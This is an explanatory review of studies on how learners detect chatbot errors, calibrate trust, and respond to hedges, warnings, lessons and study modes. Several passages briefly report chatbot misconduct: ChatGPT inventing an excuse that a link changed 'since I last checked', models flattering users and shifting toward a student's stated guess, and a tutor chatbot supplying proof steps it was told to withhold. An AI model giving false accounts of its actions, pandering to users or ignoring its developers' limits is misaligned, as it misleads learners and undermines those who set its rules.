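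People who overestimate their own competence can also rely on AI too little. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which such people tended to reject AI advice they should have taken. Koch also describes *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), in which people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence an AI expressed and stayed there after the AI was gone. A student who has spent an evening with a confident-sounding chatbot might then go into an exam feeling surer than they should.

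### Does knowing the subject help?

Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how well they would do on similar questions in each of the ten subjects. With GPT-3.5, people who expected to get more than half right had an AUC of 0.60 and a calibration error of 28.9 points, compared with 0.58 and 29.2 points for the rest. Neither difference was meaningful, and the results with PaLM 2 were similar.

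This finding seems to contradict the argument that novices catch the fewest errors, but the researchers asked people how much they thought they knew and didn't test it. Few participants claimed much knowledge. The typical estimate ranged from 30% to 45% depending on the subject, and guessing among four options gives 25%. The study therefore mostly compared novices who differed slightly in how much they thought they knew.

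Where researchers measured ability, it made a large difference. Participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment took a two-minute reasoning test, and those who scored one standard deviation higher had about a quarter of the odds of following wrong advice. Higher trust in AI went with odds about 3.5 times as high. On these puzzles, reasoning ability plays much the same part as subject knowledge, because someone who can solve the puzzle can check the chatbot's answer. The Duke students' d′ of about 2.2 corresponds to an AUC of 0.94, far above 0.59, though their knowledge of physics may not explain the whole gap.

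Knowing the subject therefore probably helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, but calibration in the strict sense may not require it. A beginner who knew a model's error rate in introductory statistics could match their confidence to that rate. None of these experiments gave people an error rate, so they don't show whether beginners would use one.

Most of the participants in these experiments were adults answering questions for a small payment, with no reason to remember the material. Learners have more reason to think an answer through, but they seldom get both a reward for each right answer and feedback within seconds, the combination that helped most in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. In the closest comparison, people who studied statistics with a faulty chatbot reported about 15% of its errors, close to the 20% of wrong advice that people rejected in Shaw and Nave's first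 experiment.

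## How noticed errors change trust

An error can lower a learner's trust in a chatbot only if the learner notices it. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 answers in 100 wrong. The imaginary novice catches 15% of errors, so they notice 1.5 on average. The expert catches 80%, so they notice 8. If they judge the chatbot by the errors they notice, the novice will estimate its error rate at 1.5% and the expert at 8%.

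The novice may go a long time without noticing an error. The chance of noticing none in the first 20 answers is 74% for the novice and 19% for the expert. A novice who has seen 20 apparently good answers has a reason to trust the chatbot, but trusts it too much.

Both readers also suspect 5% of the right answers. If they never check their suspicions, the error rate that they perceive is

perceived error rate = *eh* + (1 − *e*)*f* = *f* + *e*(*h* − *f*),

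where *e* is the true error rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-rejection rate. This gives 6% for the novice and 12.5% for the expert, who now overestimates the true rate. If a better model reduces the true rate from 10% to 2%, the perceived rate falls by almost half for the expert, to 6.5%, but only to 5.2% for the novice. The novice's impression therefore depends very little on how accurate the chatbot is.

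In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 49% of the ChatGPT users surveyed said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor drop and 31% a significant loss. Some of those who reported no change may have been wary from the start. One user still put their trust at 90–95% because the answers were usually very good. At least two others seem to have lost trust only when the survey showed them an example of a hallucination. One wrote that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure.

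### Abandoning a system that is usually right

People can also lose too much trust. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied people choosing between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. In the first of five studies, 361 people predicted how well business school applicants had later performed. Some first saw how accurate the model's forecasts were, some saw how accurate their own were, and others saw both or neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay.

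The model's forecasts would have earned participants an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own. But people who had seen the model's results, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it. They were also less confident in it, averaging 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 for people who had seen no forecasts.

Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. As a group, they were still less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. The same happened in a task where people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Dietvorst and colleagues call this reluctance algorithm aversion and argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

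Later experiments found limits to the effect. According to *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, the effect disappears as the error people see becomes smaller. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that trust generally rose as people saw that a system was accurate, but fell after relying on it had backfired. These drops in trust were associated with worse performance on the next task.

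A model's forecast of someone's class rank is nearly always a little off, so anyone who sees the results sees errors. But a good chatbot answers most basic questions correctly, and nobody tells the learner which answers are wrong. Algorithm aversion is therefore more likely in someone who knows the subject, or who gets marked work back, than in a novice studying alone.

### Five confidently wrong answers

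Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, measured how quickly trust falls and recovers. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and stated confidence. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the result. The AI was simulated, and the researchers invented the questions so that nobody could know or look up the answers.

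Normally, the AI was right 70% of the time and its confidence was a good guide to whether it was right. After the tenth question, the researchers showed one group five wrong answers that the AI gave with 70% to 100% confidence. This group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents for a group that saw no such errors. Afterwards, it also earned 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2.

Trust barely recovered. In a follow-up that varied the number of confident errors, people who saw five bet an average of 5.4 cents up to the 40th question and 5.3 cents after it, while people who saw none bet 6.6 and 6.8 cents. A single confident error reduced bets by about half a cent, which was not statistically significant. Seven or nine errors did not reduce bets further than five did, although they reduced earnings.

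Some of this caution was sensible, because the AI had become unreliable without warning and could have done so again. Correct answers with low stated confidence damaged trust less, though they reduced earnings almost as much, to 4.2 cents per question.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Current chatbots rarely give a percentage with each answer, and the best ones are right well over 70% of the time on introductory material. The game also revealed every error, so the results show only how people react to errors they know about.

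Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, used a more realistic chatbot, with small talk generated by GPT-4o. It chatted with 120 people and made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either the chatbot itself, a web page or a second chatbot presented as an expert corrected the claim. All three corrections reduced belief in the claim about equally. But people rated the first chatbot's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 when it corrected itself and 4.8 when another source did.

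Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction did not damage the chatbot's credibility. The experiment can't establish this, because the chatbot made an error in every group, with no error-free group for comparison. It does show that who corrects an error affects trust. A student who discovers a chatbot's mistake by checking a textbook may therefore lose more trust than one whose chatbot apologises and supplies the right answer, even if both chatbots are equally likely to be wrong next time.

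### How much one error should count

How much trust a learner should lose after noticing an error depends on how many good answers they have had and how well they can judge answers. Suppose a chatbot is either good at statistics, with 1% of its answers wrong, or poor, with 20% wrong. A poor chatbot is 20 times as likely to give a wrong answer, so one confirmed error multiplies the odds that this chatbot is poor by 20. This applies to both novices and experts, because a learner with a low hit rate misses the same share of errors from either kind of chatbot.

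An answer in which the reader notices no error is evidence that the chatbot is good, and the evidence is stronger if the reader catches more errors. Someone who catches every error finds nothing wrong with 99% of the good chatbot's answers and 80% of the poor one's, so about 14 such answers in a row would cancel out one noticed error. The expert, who misses a fifth of errors, needs about 18, and the novice needs about 103 because most of the poor chatbot's errors look fine to a novice.

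A novice who catches 15% of errors misses, on average, five or six for each one they notice. They should therefore take a noticed error more seriously than an expert with the same record of apparently good answers. Apparent algorithm aversion in a novice could be a reasonable response to weak evidence.

An error is also stronger evidence about some questions than about others. A chatbot that misreads one graph will probably misread similar graphs, but may still define the p-value correctly. An invented reference suggests that the model guesses when it lacks information, which it may do in any subject where its knowledge has gaps.

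Players in Dhuliawala and colleagues' game drew roughly this distinction. In another version, the AI answered both trivia and maths questions but made confident errors on only one kind. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind and by 0.53 cents on the other, so more than half of the loss of trust carried over.

### Trusting the source on other subjects

The novelist Michael Crichton described a reader who finds many mistakes in a newspaper story on a familiar subject, then turns the page and believes the foreign news. He called this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, and contrasted it with a legal doctrine that a witness who is untruthful about one thing is untruthful about everything. Nielsen applies the idea to AI in *The "A" in "AI" Stands For Amnesia*.

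The idea is a conjecture with little evidence behind it. The betting game is partial evidence against it, since distrust did spread from one kind of question to the other. But participants met both kinds of question within minutes of each other and didn't have to notice the errors themselves. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* said they would never trust ChatGPT on important and complex questions in areas they knew nothing about, which is the opposite of amnesia. Others, who fit Crichton's description better, said they always checked ChatGPT's output but admitted to relying uncritically on its summaries.

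People could also behave as Crichton described without forgetting anything. Suppose a statistician asks a chatbot 100 questions about statistics and 100 about medieval history, and it gets 10 wrong in each. With the hit rates above, the statistician notices 8 errors in statistics and 1 or 2 in history. If they judge the chatbot on each subject by the errors they noticed there, they will conclude that it is much better at history. To separate this explanation from amnesia, researchers would have to show people errors in their own field and then measure their trust in another.

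Students report noticing errors mostly in fields they know. In Shoufan and Esmaeil's survey, computer engineering students mostly named subjects close to their degree, such as programming, mathematics and electrical engineering. About a quarter of the comments were about general information or specific, unfamiliar topics. The survey can't show whether the students' trust in other subjects changed.

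### How people explain the errors

How far someone generalises from an error also depends on what they think caused it. Many of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students correctly attributed errors to the model predicting likely words. Others thought errors happen because the model searches a database and makes something up when it finds nothing, because its code has a bug, or because the user wrote a poor prompt.

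A student who thinks the chatbot looks up answers in a database will expect errors on obscure topics and trust it on common ones. This is often right, because models do invent more about poorly covered subjects. But it gives the student no reason to doubt a fluent but wrong explanation of the p-value, a topic that thousands of web pages discuss. A student who blames an error on the prompt may rewrite the prompt and then trust the new answer, whether or not the wording caused the error.

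Asking a chatbot why it made a mistake is unlikely to settle the question. In *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, a master's thesis at Radboud University, Erdal (2025) analysed 24 real conversations in which users confronted a chatbot with its errors. Some users contradicted the false claim with what they knew, and some tested the chatbot with questions they could already answer. Others suggested an explanation for it to confirm, such as that it had hallucinated or deceived them, and some just complained.

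In one conversation, a user repeatedly asked ChatGPT for a link to a laptop's support page and kept getting wrong ones. When the user complained, ChatGPT replied that the link might have changed "since I last checked", although it had never checked any link. Erdal argues that such explanations are misleading because the model has no memory of why it produced its earlier answer, and that they tend to mirror the user's framing. A user who asks about deception may therefore get a different explanation of the same error than a user who asks about a technical fault.

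The link excuse suggests a one-off problem, so it would give the user little reason to distrust the next link. Chatbots that search the web can now open a page before recommending it, so the same excuse might sometimes be true today. The 24 conversations don't show how common these reactions are, because Erdal selected cases where users had noticed an error and pursued it. A novice can rarely do what the first two groups did, because contradicting a claim or setting a test question requires knowing the answer.

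### Complaining and carrying on

People often keep using a chatbot after they notice its errors. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews that its model, Claude, conducted with 80,508 Claude users in December 2025. Unreliability, which included hallucinations, fake citations and the burden of checking answers, was the most common concern at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3%. Yet 81% of the users said AI had taken a step towards what they wanted from it.

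Claude also sorted the answers into categories, and people who had given up on AI because of its errors were unlikely to take part. The general public seems to worry about other things. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans from about the same time, Anthropic (2026) found the most common fears were job loss (64%) and cognitive dependency (56%). Chatbot users have more chances to see mistakes, which may explain some of the difference, but the two surveys also asked different questions.

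People who lose some trust in a chatbot don't always use it less. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* had become a bit suspicious of ChatGPT but kept using it as much as before, while another whose trust had fallen had gone back to searching with Google. Continuing to use an unreliable tool can be reasonable if the alternatives are worse or slower.

Heavy use might also make errors harder to notice. In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities. Students one standard deviation higher in trust of generative AI were 0.64 standard deviations higher in routine use, with the other factors in the analysis held constant. Routine use was in turn associated with less reflection (standardised coefficient −0.66), less critical thinking (−0.41) and less need to understand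 the material (−0.21). These associations did not differ significantly between junior and senior students, or between those with more and less experience of AI.

Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a cycle in which students let AI think for them, get worse at thinking and then depend on AI more. Noticing errors could normally interrupt this cycle by lowering students' trust. But if reflecting less halved the share of errors the novice catches, the novice would notice fewer than one error in 100 answers instead of 1.5, and would have even less reason to become wary.

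The survey can't establish that this happens. Students answered it only once, so those who already reflected less may simply have used AI more. They also rated their own habits, and those who reflect a lot may be more critical of how well they do it. Nobody measured how many errors they caught. Some of the published confidence intervals don't contain their own estimates, so the exact sizes of the associations are uncertain too.

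### Losing trust in the tool or confidence in oneself

A beginner who loses marks for repeating a chatbot's wrong definition of the p-value may trust the chatbot less if they remember where the definition came from. If they don't remember, they may decide that they are bad at statistics. In the statistics experiment by Li, Song and colleagues, errors that learners failed to detect lowered their belief in their own ability.

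Erdal mentions an interview in which Kim Kardashian, who was studying law, blamed ChatGPT for making her fail tests and described yelling at it. She knew where the wrong answers came from, so she could get angry at the tool.

Dietvorst and colleagues measured people's confidence in their own forecasts separately from their confidence in a model's. In the three studies that tested the effect of seeing one's own results, people's errors did not significantly lower their confidence in their own forecasts, even though these errors were larger than the model's. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model every time. Participants knew whose errors they were seeing, whereas a learner who unknowingly repeats a chatbot's mistake sees only their own wrong answer.

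Both kinds of confidence affect reliance because people compare the tool with themselves. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, people usually chose the model only if they were more confident in it than in the human forecaster. A noticed error makes the chatbot look worse in this comparison and may lead a learner to reject good answers, as the Duke students did with a fifth of the right solutions. If an unnoticed error loses the learner marks, the chatbot can look better by comparison, so being misled may lead the learner to rely on it more. None of these studies tested that possibility directly.

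## What helps learners catch errors or avoid them

Learners who don't notice a chatbot's errors have little reason to become more careful, so they usually need outside help, such as a change in the chatbot's design, a warning or a lesson. A good remedy makes learners accept fewer wrong answers without making them reject more right ones or learn less.

### Shorter answers and constant doubt

Li, Song and colleagues tested two changes to an error-prone chatbot in their 2026 study. One version gave shorter answers, and another expressed uncertainty in every answer.

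Shorter answers helped learners detect errors that involved a logical fallacy, but didn't lead them to use other resources more. A faulty step from one sentence to the next is probably easier to question when there is no padding between the two. A false definition on its own contains no such step, so the learner would still need a textbook to catch it.

Shorter answers may also help, since Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident without helping them judge whether an answer was right. But a beginner may need the explanation that a short answer leaves out. Software can also reduce overload. Liu and colleagues built a tool that steers teacher-configured chatbots away from common failures and tested it with 200 people playing students. The number of targeted failures per conversation fell by 65%, but the largest reductions were in overloaded replies and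 in asking several questions at once, rather than in false statements.

The chatbot version that always expressed uncertainty led learners to adopt fewer wrong answers, but had mixed effects on learning. Li, Song and colleagues conclude that expressions of uncertainty need to be more credible, and that learners need help staying engaged when they stop using the chatbot.

If a chatbot adds "I may be wrong" to every answer, the phrase can't help anyone decide which answers to doubt. In general,

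odds that a hedged answer is wrong = odds that any answer is wrong × (share of wrong answers hedged / share of right answers hedged).

If a chatbot hedges every answer, it hedges 100% of both right and wrong answers, so a hedge doesn't change the odds that an answer is wrong. The learner can only become more suspicious of all answers. The imaginary novice, who catches 15% of errors and rejects 5% of right answers, would have to reject about 13% of right answers to catch 30% of errors. If 5% of answers are wrong, the novice rejects about ten more right answers for each extra error caught. More suspicion could still be worthwhile if the chatbot is often wrong or the learner thought it was never wrong.

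### What selective uncertainty would take

A chatbot that hedges mainly when it is wrong would be much more useful. Suppose it hedges 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, it would hedge 30 wrong ones and 95 right ones, so a hedged answer would have a 24% chance of being wrong and an unhedged one 2.3%. The novice's five-minute check, which reveals 40% of errors, is worth making on a hedged answer if a missed error would waste more than 52 minutes. For an answer picked at random, the threshold was 250 minutes.

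To flag its likely errors, a model needs an internal signal that it may be wrong, and its wording has to reflect that signal. The models in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments had fairly informative internal signals, but their explanations conveyed little of them. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes a test in which chatbots had to identify details such as an article's headline and date from an excerpt. ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time but hedged only 7.5% of its responses. Even if every hedge had fallen on a wrong answer, the hedges would have flagged only about 11% of the errors.

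Scoring that rewards abstention would give developers a reason to train models to hedge when their confidence is low. But such hedging can't flag errors that a model makes consistently and with confidence, such as the physics mistakes that GPT-5.1 repeated in all 100 attempts.

Learners also have to act on the hedge, and some evidence suggests they do. In *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*, Li, Liu and colleagues recorded how 19 high school students used a language model to answer questions about current events. Students checked only 3 of the 16 answers that the model stated outright, but 6 of the 10 that mentioned the model's limits or recommended checking. When it gave no answer, they all looked elsewhere. The numbers are small, and some students contributed several answers. Still, one student accepted a confident wrong answer about a basketball player but checked a later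 one that mentioned the limits of the model's training data.

### Highlighted words and displayed sources

A chatbot can mark the doubtful parts of an answer instead of adding a phrase. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 US graduates who did not work in medicine. Each person saw GPT-4o-mini's answers to eight hard medical questions, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or red highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability. Everyone could open links in the answer or search the web.

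This table converts their estimates of how often people agreed with the model into rejection rates and d′.

| Display | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 48% | 17% | 0.9 |
| One score per answer | 45% | 23% | 0.6 |
| A score per reasoning step | 48% | 18% | 0.9 |
| Highlighted words | 43% | 11% | 1.0 |

None of the displays significantly improved accuracy, and the small differences in d′ could be due to chance. Highlighting words increased how often people agreed with the model overall, from 67% to 73%. Perhaps people assumed that the text without highlighting had been checked.

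Word probabilities are also a poor guide to truth. In a wrong definition of the p-value, a model might split its probability between "chance" and "probability", which are interchangeable there, and assign high probability to the false part. The scores in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment came from asking the model to rate itself, and they deliberately didn't select questions on which the ratings were good. The experiment is therefore a fair test of the displays available for that model, but it doesn't show what people would do with a reliable signal.

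How a model words its uncertainty may also matter. *U-Lens* (2026) lists earlier studies in which expressing uncertainty in words affected trust, reliance and performance. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a finding that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal version of the phrase did.

Displayed sources helped some participants realise that the model had made a mistake, because its links were broken or irrelevant. But people can also treat a display meant to encourage checking as a substitute for it. Those who saw a score for each reasoning step opened fewer links than those who were shown no measure of uncertainty, and searched the web on about 25% of questions instead of 34%. One of them saw no need to check because the tool had already summarised the key information.

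Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 16 people to think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT, and found that the participants paid attention to inconsistencies in its explanations. A novice will miss many of these inconsistencies.

Showing the evidence before the AI's answer might encourage people to judge for themselves. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), 552 US adults practised judging health claims, seeing either the AI's answer or the evidence first. About eight days later, 474 of them judged new claims using evidence but no AI. Those who had seen the evidence first had about 21% lower odds of judging a claim correctly than those who had seen the answer first, a difference just short of significance. The AI was always right during practice, so the experiment can't show which order helps people catch errors.

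### Warnings

A standing notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" may prompt people to use knowledge they already have, but, like hedging every answer, it can't show them which answers are wrong.

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, found that a warning made people rate false answers as slightly less accurate without changing their ratings of true ones. They showed 419 people answers from GPT-3.5, a third of them true, a third subtly false and a third wildly false. For example, the true answer about the sun's color seen from space was white, the subtly false one was pale violet and the wildly false one was neon green. About half the participants saw a warning with each answer that it might be inaccurate. On a five-point scale of accuracy, the warning lowered the average rating of subtly false answers from 3.29 to 3.13 and of wildly false ones from 2.56 to 2.30.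 Ratings of true answers stayed at about 4.0.

The warning slightly lowered belief in falsehoods without lowering belief in truths. People who saw it still rated the subtly false answers above the middle of the scale. Most of them probably knew something about the sun's colour, whereas a beginner who reads a false definition of the p-value has less knowledge to check it against.

In a German experiment with 508 adults in October 2023, a disclaimer about a chatbot's unknown data sources and possible quality problems had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. All participants read a conversation about nanoparticles in sunscreen after the disclaimer stage. More than half failed a check of whether they had taken in what they were told about the data sources, but excluding them didn't change the result.

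Everything the chatbot said about sunscreen was true, and a good warning should not change belief in true statements. The result therefore agrees with what Nahar and colleagues found for true answers, but it doesn't show whether the disclaimer would have helped with false ones.

Only one of these experiments took place in a classroom, and it measured behaviour instead of ratings. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief studied 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo who solved equations with help from a cartoon fox called Maddox. Some students read a warning that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The others saw only an instruction to read his messages carefully. Students who saw the warning asked for more hints (1.09 per step compared with 0.75), but they didn't make significantly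 fewer mistakes or spend significantly more time.

It is hard to say whether asking for more hints is good. The hints came from Maddox, the source students had been warned to doubt, so asking for another one isn't an independent check. Students may have wanted clarification or felt less sure of themselves. Maddox's hints came from fixed rules and contained no errors for students to catch. Nagashima and colleagues also don't report results from the learning test, because class cancellations kept many students from taking it.

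### Lessons about hallucination

Unlike a one-line warning, a lesson can explain when errors happen and how to check for them. Li, Liu and colleagues studied 19 students who took a 2.5-hour lesson during a summer course in June 2025. The lesson covered why models lack recent information, why they invent references and flatter users, and how to verify answers with other sources.

Before the course, all 19 students agreed that models can be wrong. But only one could describe the problem of missing recent information, and only three could describe how the way a model chooses words leads to made-up information. After the lesson, 16 could describe the first problem and 18 could describe the second.

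When the students answered questions about current events, the number who accepted a model's answer without checking fell from nine to one. But when they had to find ten links to support an argument, the number who handed in sources that didn't exist fell only from seven to four. Three of those four had checked their answers in the current events task, so they knew how to check but didn't do it consistently.

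The difference is consistent with how much effort checking takes. Searching for one fact takes about as much effort as asking a chatbot, whereas opening ten links is tedious. Feedback may also have helped, because the class reviewed the answers to the first set of factual questions but not the links. One student who switched to Google explained, "Last time, LLM lied to me."

This evidence is encouraging but limited. There was no comparison group, the second factual task had only two questions, and students did it straight after the lesson, when they knew what their teachers wanted to see. Those who improved mostly did so by going to a better source rather than by getting better at recognising errors. Avoiding errors in this way may be the more realistic goal for beginners.

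### Teaching people where a model fails

Another approach is to teach people which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues used software to find groups of questions on which GPT-3.5 often failed, describe each group and teach users the descriptions. The training didn't make people more accurate when they answered questions with the model's help. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) investigated why.

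A pattern is worth teaching if it covers a large share of a model's errors and the model often fails on questions that fit it. Stringham and colleagues required the model to get at least one in three of those questions wrong. On a set of 4,900 school maths problems, GPT-3.5 had five such patterns, which together covered 38% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11%, so someone who learned it perfectly would still get no warning of the other 89%. Better models may leave fewer patterns to teach, although this comparison covers only one set of problems.

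The software was also poor at describing the patterns that did exist. The 2023 method's descriptions never averaged more than 3.25 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how well they matched known patterns. Giving GPT-4o a list of the errors and asking what they had in common worked better in most cases.

The original test may also have hidden some of the training's benefit. A person can correctly decide not to trust the model and still get the question wrong because they don't know the answer. Stringham and colleagues therefore asked 20 people to predict when GPT-3.5 would fail, and 18 predicted better after the training. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. They saw the same questions before and after the training, so practice could explain part of the gain.

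The training also made some predictions worse. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% for questions about global facts but fell from 50% to 31% for high school statistics. People seem to have applied the descriptions to the wrong questions. Beginners may be especially prone to this, because it takes some knowledge of a subject to recognise what kind of question one is asking.

### Learning the basics first

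In Stevens News, Li suggests that students might do better to learn the basics of a concept before using a chatbot to study it. This should work if prior knowledge helps people catch errors. Nobody seems to have tested this, but one experiment has tested a short delay.

In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) had 334 university students study an economics text for 25 minutes and then take a test without help. One group had only the text, one could also use an AI tutor throughout, and one had to read for 10 minutes before the tutor became available. Students with continuous access scored 0.34 standard deviations above those with only the text. Students with delayed access didn't do significantly better than the text-only group, although the researchers had expected the delay to help. The gap between the two tutor groups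 was 0.21 standard deviations (p = 0.066), so it may be partly or wholly due to chance.

Students who had to wait to use the tutor sent a burst of long prompts as soon as they could, while the others gradually asked more as they read. The tutor most helped students who knew less at the start, and Li's suggestion would keep those students away from it.

But ten minutes of reading is too little to learn the basics of a subject. The tutor also retrieved passages from the course text to answer questions, and the researchers planted no errors. Learners who wait to use a tutor miss some good explanations, and the main benefit of waiting is better protection against bad ones, so waiting is unlikely to help much when the tutor is accurate. It makes more sense with a chatbot that is often wrong.

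Trying a problem before asking for help, which is different from waiting a fixed time, gives the learner something to compare with the model's answer. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model's explanations improved test results most when students had first attempted the problems alone.

### Study modes

Several AI companies offer study modes. According to *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025), ChatGPT's Study Mode asks questions and gives hints instead of the full answer, and Gemini's Guided Learning explains concepts gradually and checks the learner's understanding. Both modes change how much the model reveals, but neither description includes a step that checks whether the hints are true.

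A hint can be as wrong as an answer, and it is harder to recognise as a claim. For example, a tutor that mistakes a p-value for the probability that an app makes no difference might ask a beginner, "If there is a 3% chance that the app makes no difference, how likely is it that the app works?" A beginner who replies "97%" has accepted the error without seeing it stated.

Study modes don't always withhold answers. *TeachLM* (2025) describes informal tests of the modes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offered that year, which relied on adding instructions to the companies' models. The modes sometimes gave answers away and often missed what the learner needed. The models have since improved, but students can also push for answers. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out that developers build and test step-by-step guidance on the assumption that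 students will go along with it.

In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) saw students resist such guidance in a university course on mathematical proof. The researchers instructed their chatbot not to give complete proof steps, but when a student wrote "I don't know, tell me", it supplied the step. They gave 153 students access to this chatbot and a separate feedback tool, at random earlier or later in the course. Early access raised homework scores by 2.56 points but made no significant difference to scores on the next exam, which students took without AI.

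Once everyone had access, each additional 100 messages a student sent to the chatbot was associated with a 3-point lower exam score. Use of the feedback tool, which required students to submit a proof attempt first, was not associated with lower scores. Students chose how much to use each tool, so struggling students may have sent the chatbot more messages.

The feedback tool also had the instructor's reference solution, which addresses accuracy more directly than withholding answers does. Fischer and colleagues' tutor drew on the course text. Such material reduces guessing but doesn't eliminate errors. In 2023, GPT-4 made mistakes in 7% of its feedback to statistics students even when it had the lecturer's solutions.

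Experiments often combine more accurate help with features that make students think. Knowledge at Wharton describes one with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey, which compared an ordinary GPT-4 chat with a version that had teacher input and gave hints. Fischer and colleagues report that the ordinary chat harmed later exam results and that the safeguards removed the harm. Because the safer version had both teacher input and hints, it's unclear from this comparison how much of the benefit came from more accurate help and how much from making students think.

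### A procedure for the beginner

Nobody seems to have tested these steps together, but some evidence supports each one. The beginner wants to know what p = 0.03 means in the reading-app trial.

1. Keep the textbook open, and write down an answer before asking. Students who had the text and an AI tutor side by side throughout did best in Fischer and colleagues' experiment, and a model's explanations seem to help most after an attempt. The beginner writes, "There is a 3% chance that the app makes no difference."

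2. Leave the guess out of the question. In Arvin's tests, models shifted towards answers that the student had mentioned. The beginner asks, "What does a p-value of 0.03 mean in a trial that compares two groups?"

3. Use a leading model, let it reason, and ask for a short answer. More reasoning greatly improved Gemini 4 Carbon's results on mathematical questions, and shorter answers helped Li, Song and colleagues' learners detect faulty logic. A good model will probably answer correctly, but suppose this one replies, "There is a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true."

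4. Check a definition even if it sounds confident and matches the guess. Some learners in the 2025 statistics experiment checked only answers that conflicted with what they knew, which can't expose an error they already believe. The textbook gives the probability of a result at least this extreme *if* the null hypothesis is true. The beginner looks at what comes after "if" and sees that the chatbot has turned the assumption into the conclusion.

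5. Explain the corrected answer aloud and try it on an extreme case. Students noticed more of an automatic grader's mistakes when an interviewer asked them to judge their own answers. The beginner says, "If the app made no difference, about 3% of such trials would show a gap at least this large." Trying the chatbot's definition on the earlier example of four pupils and a tie shows that it can't be right.

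6. Correct whatever depended on the error. Because of the continued influence effect, learning the right definition may not be enough, so the beginner crosses out the first answer and rereads any other trial they interpreted in the same way.
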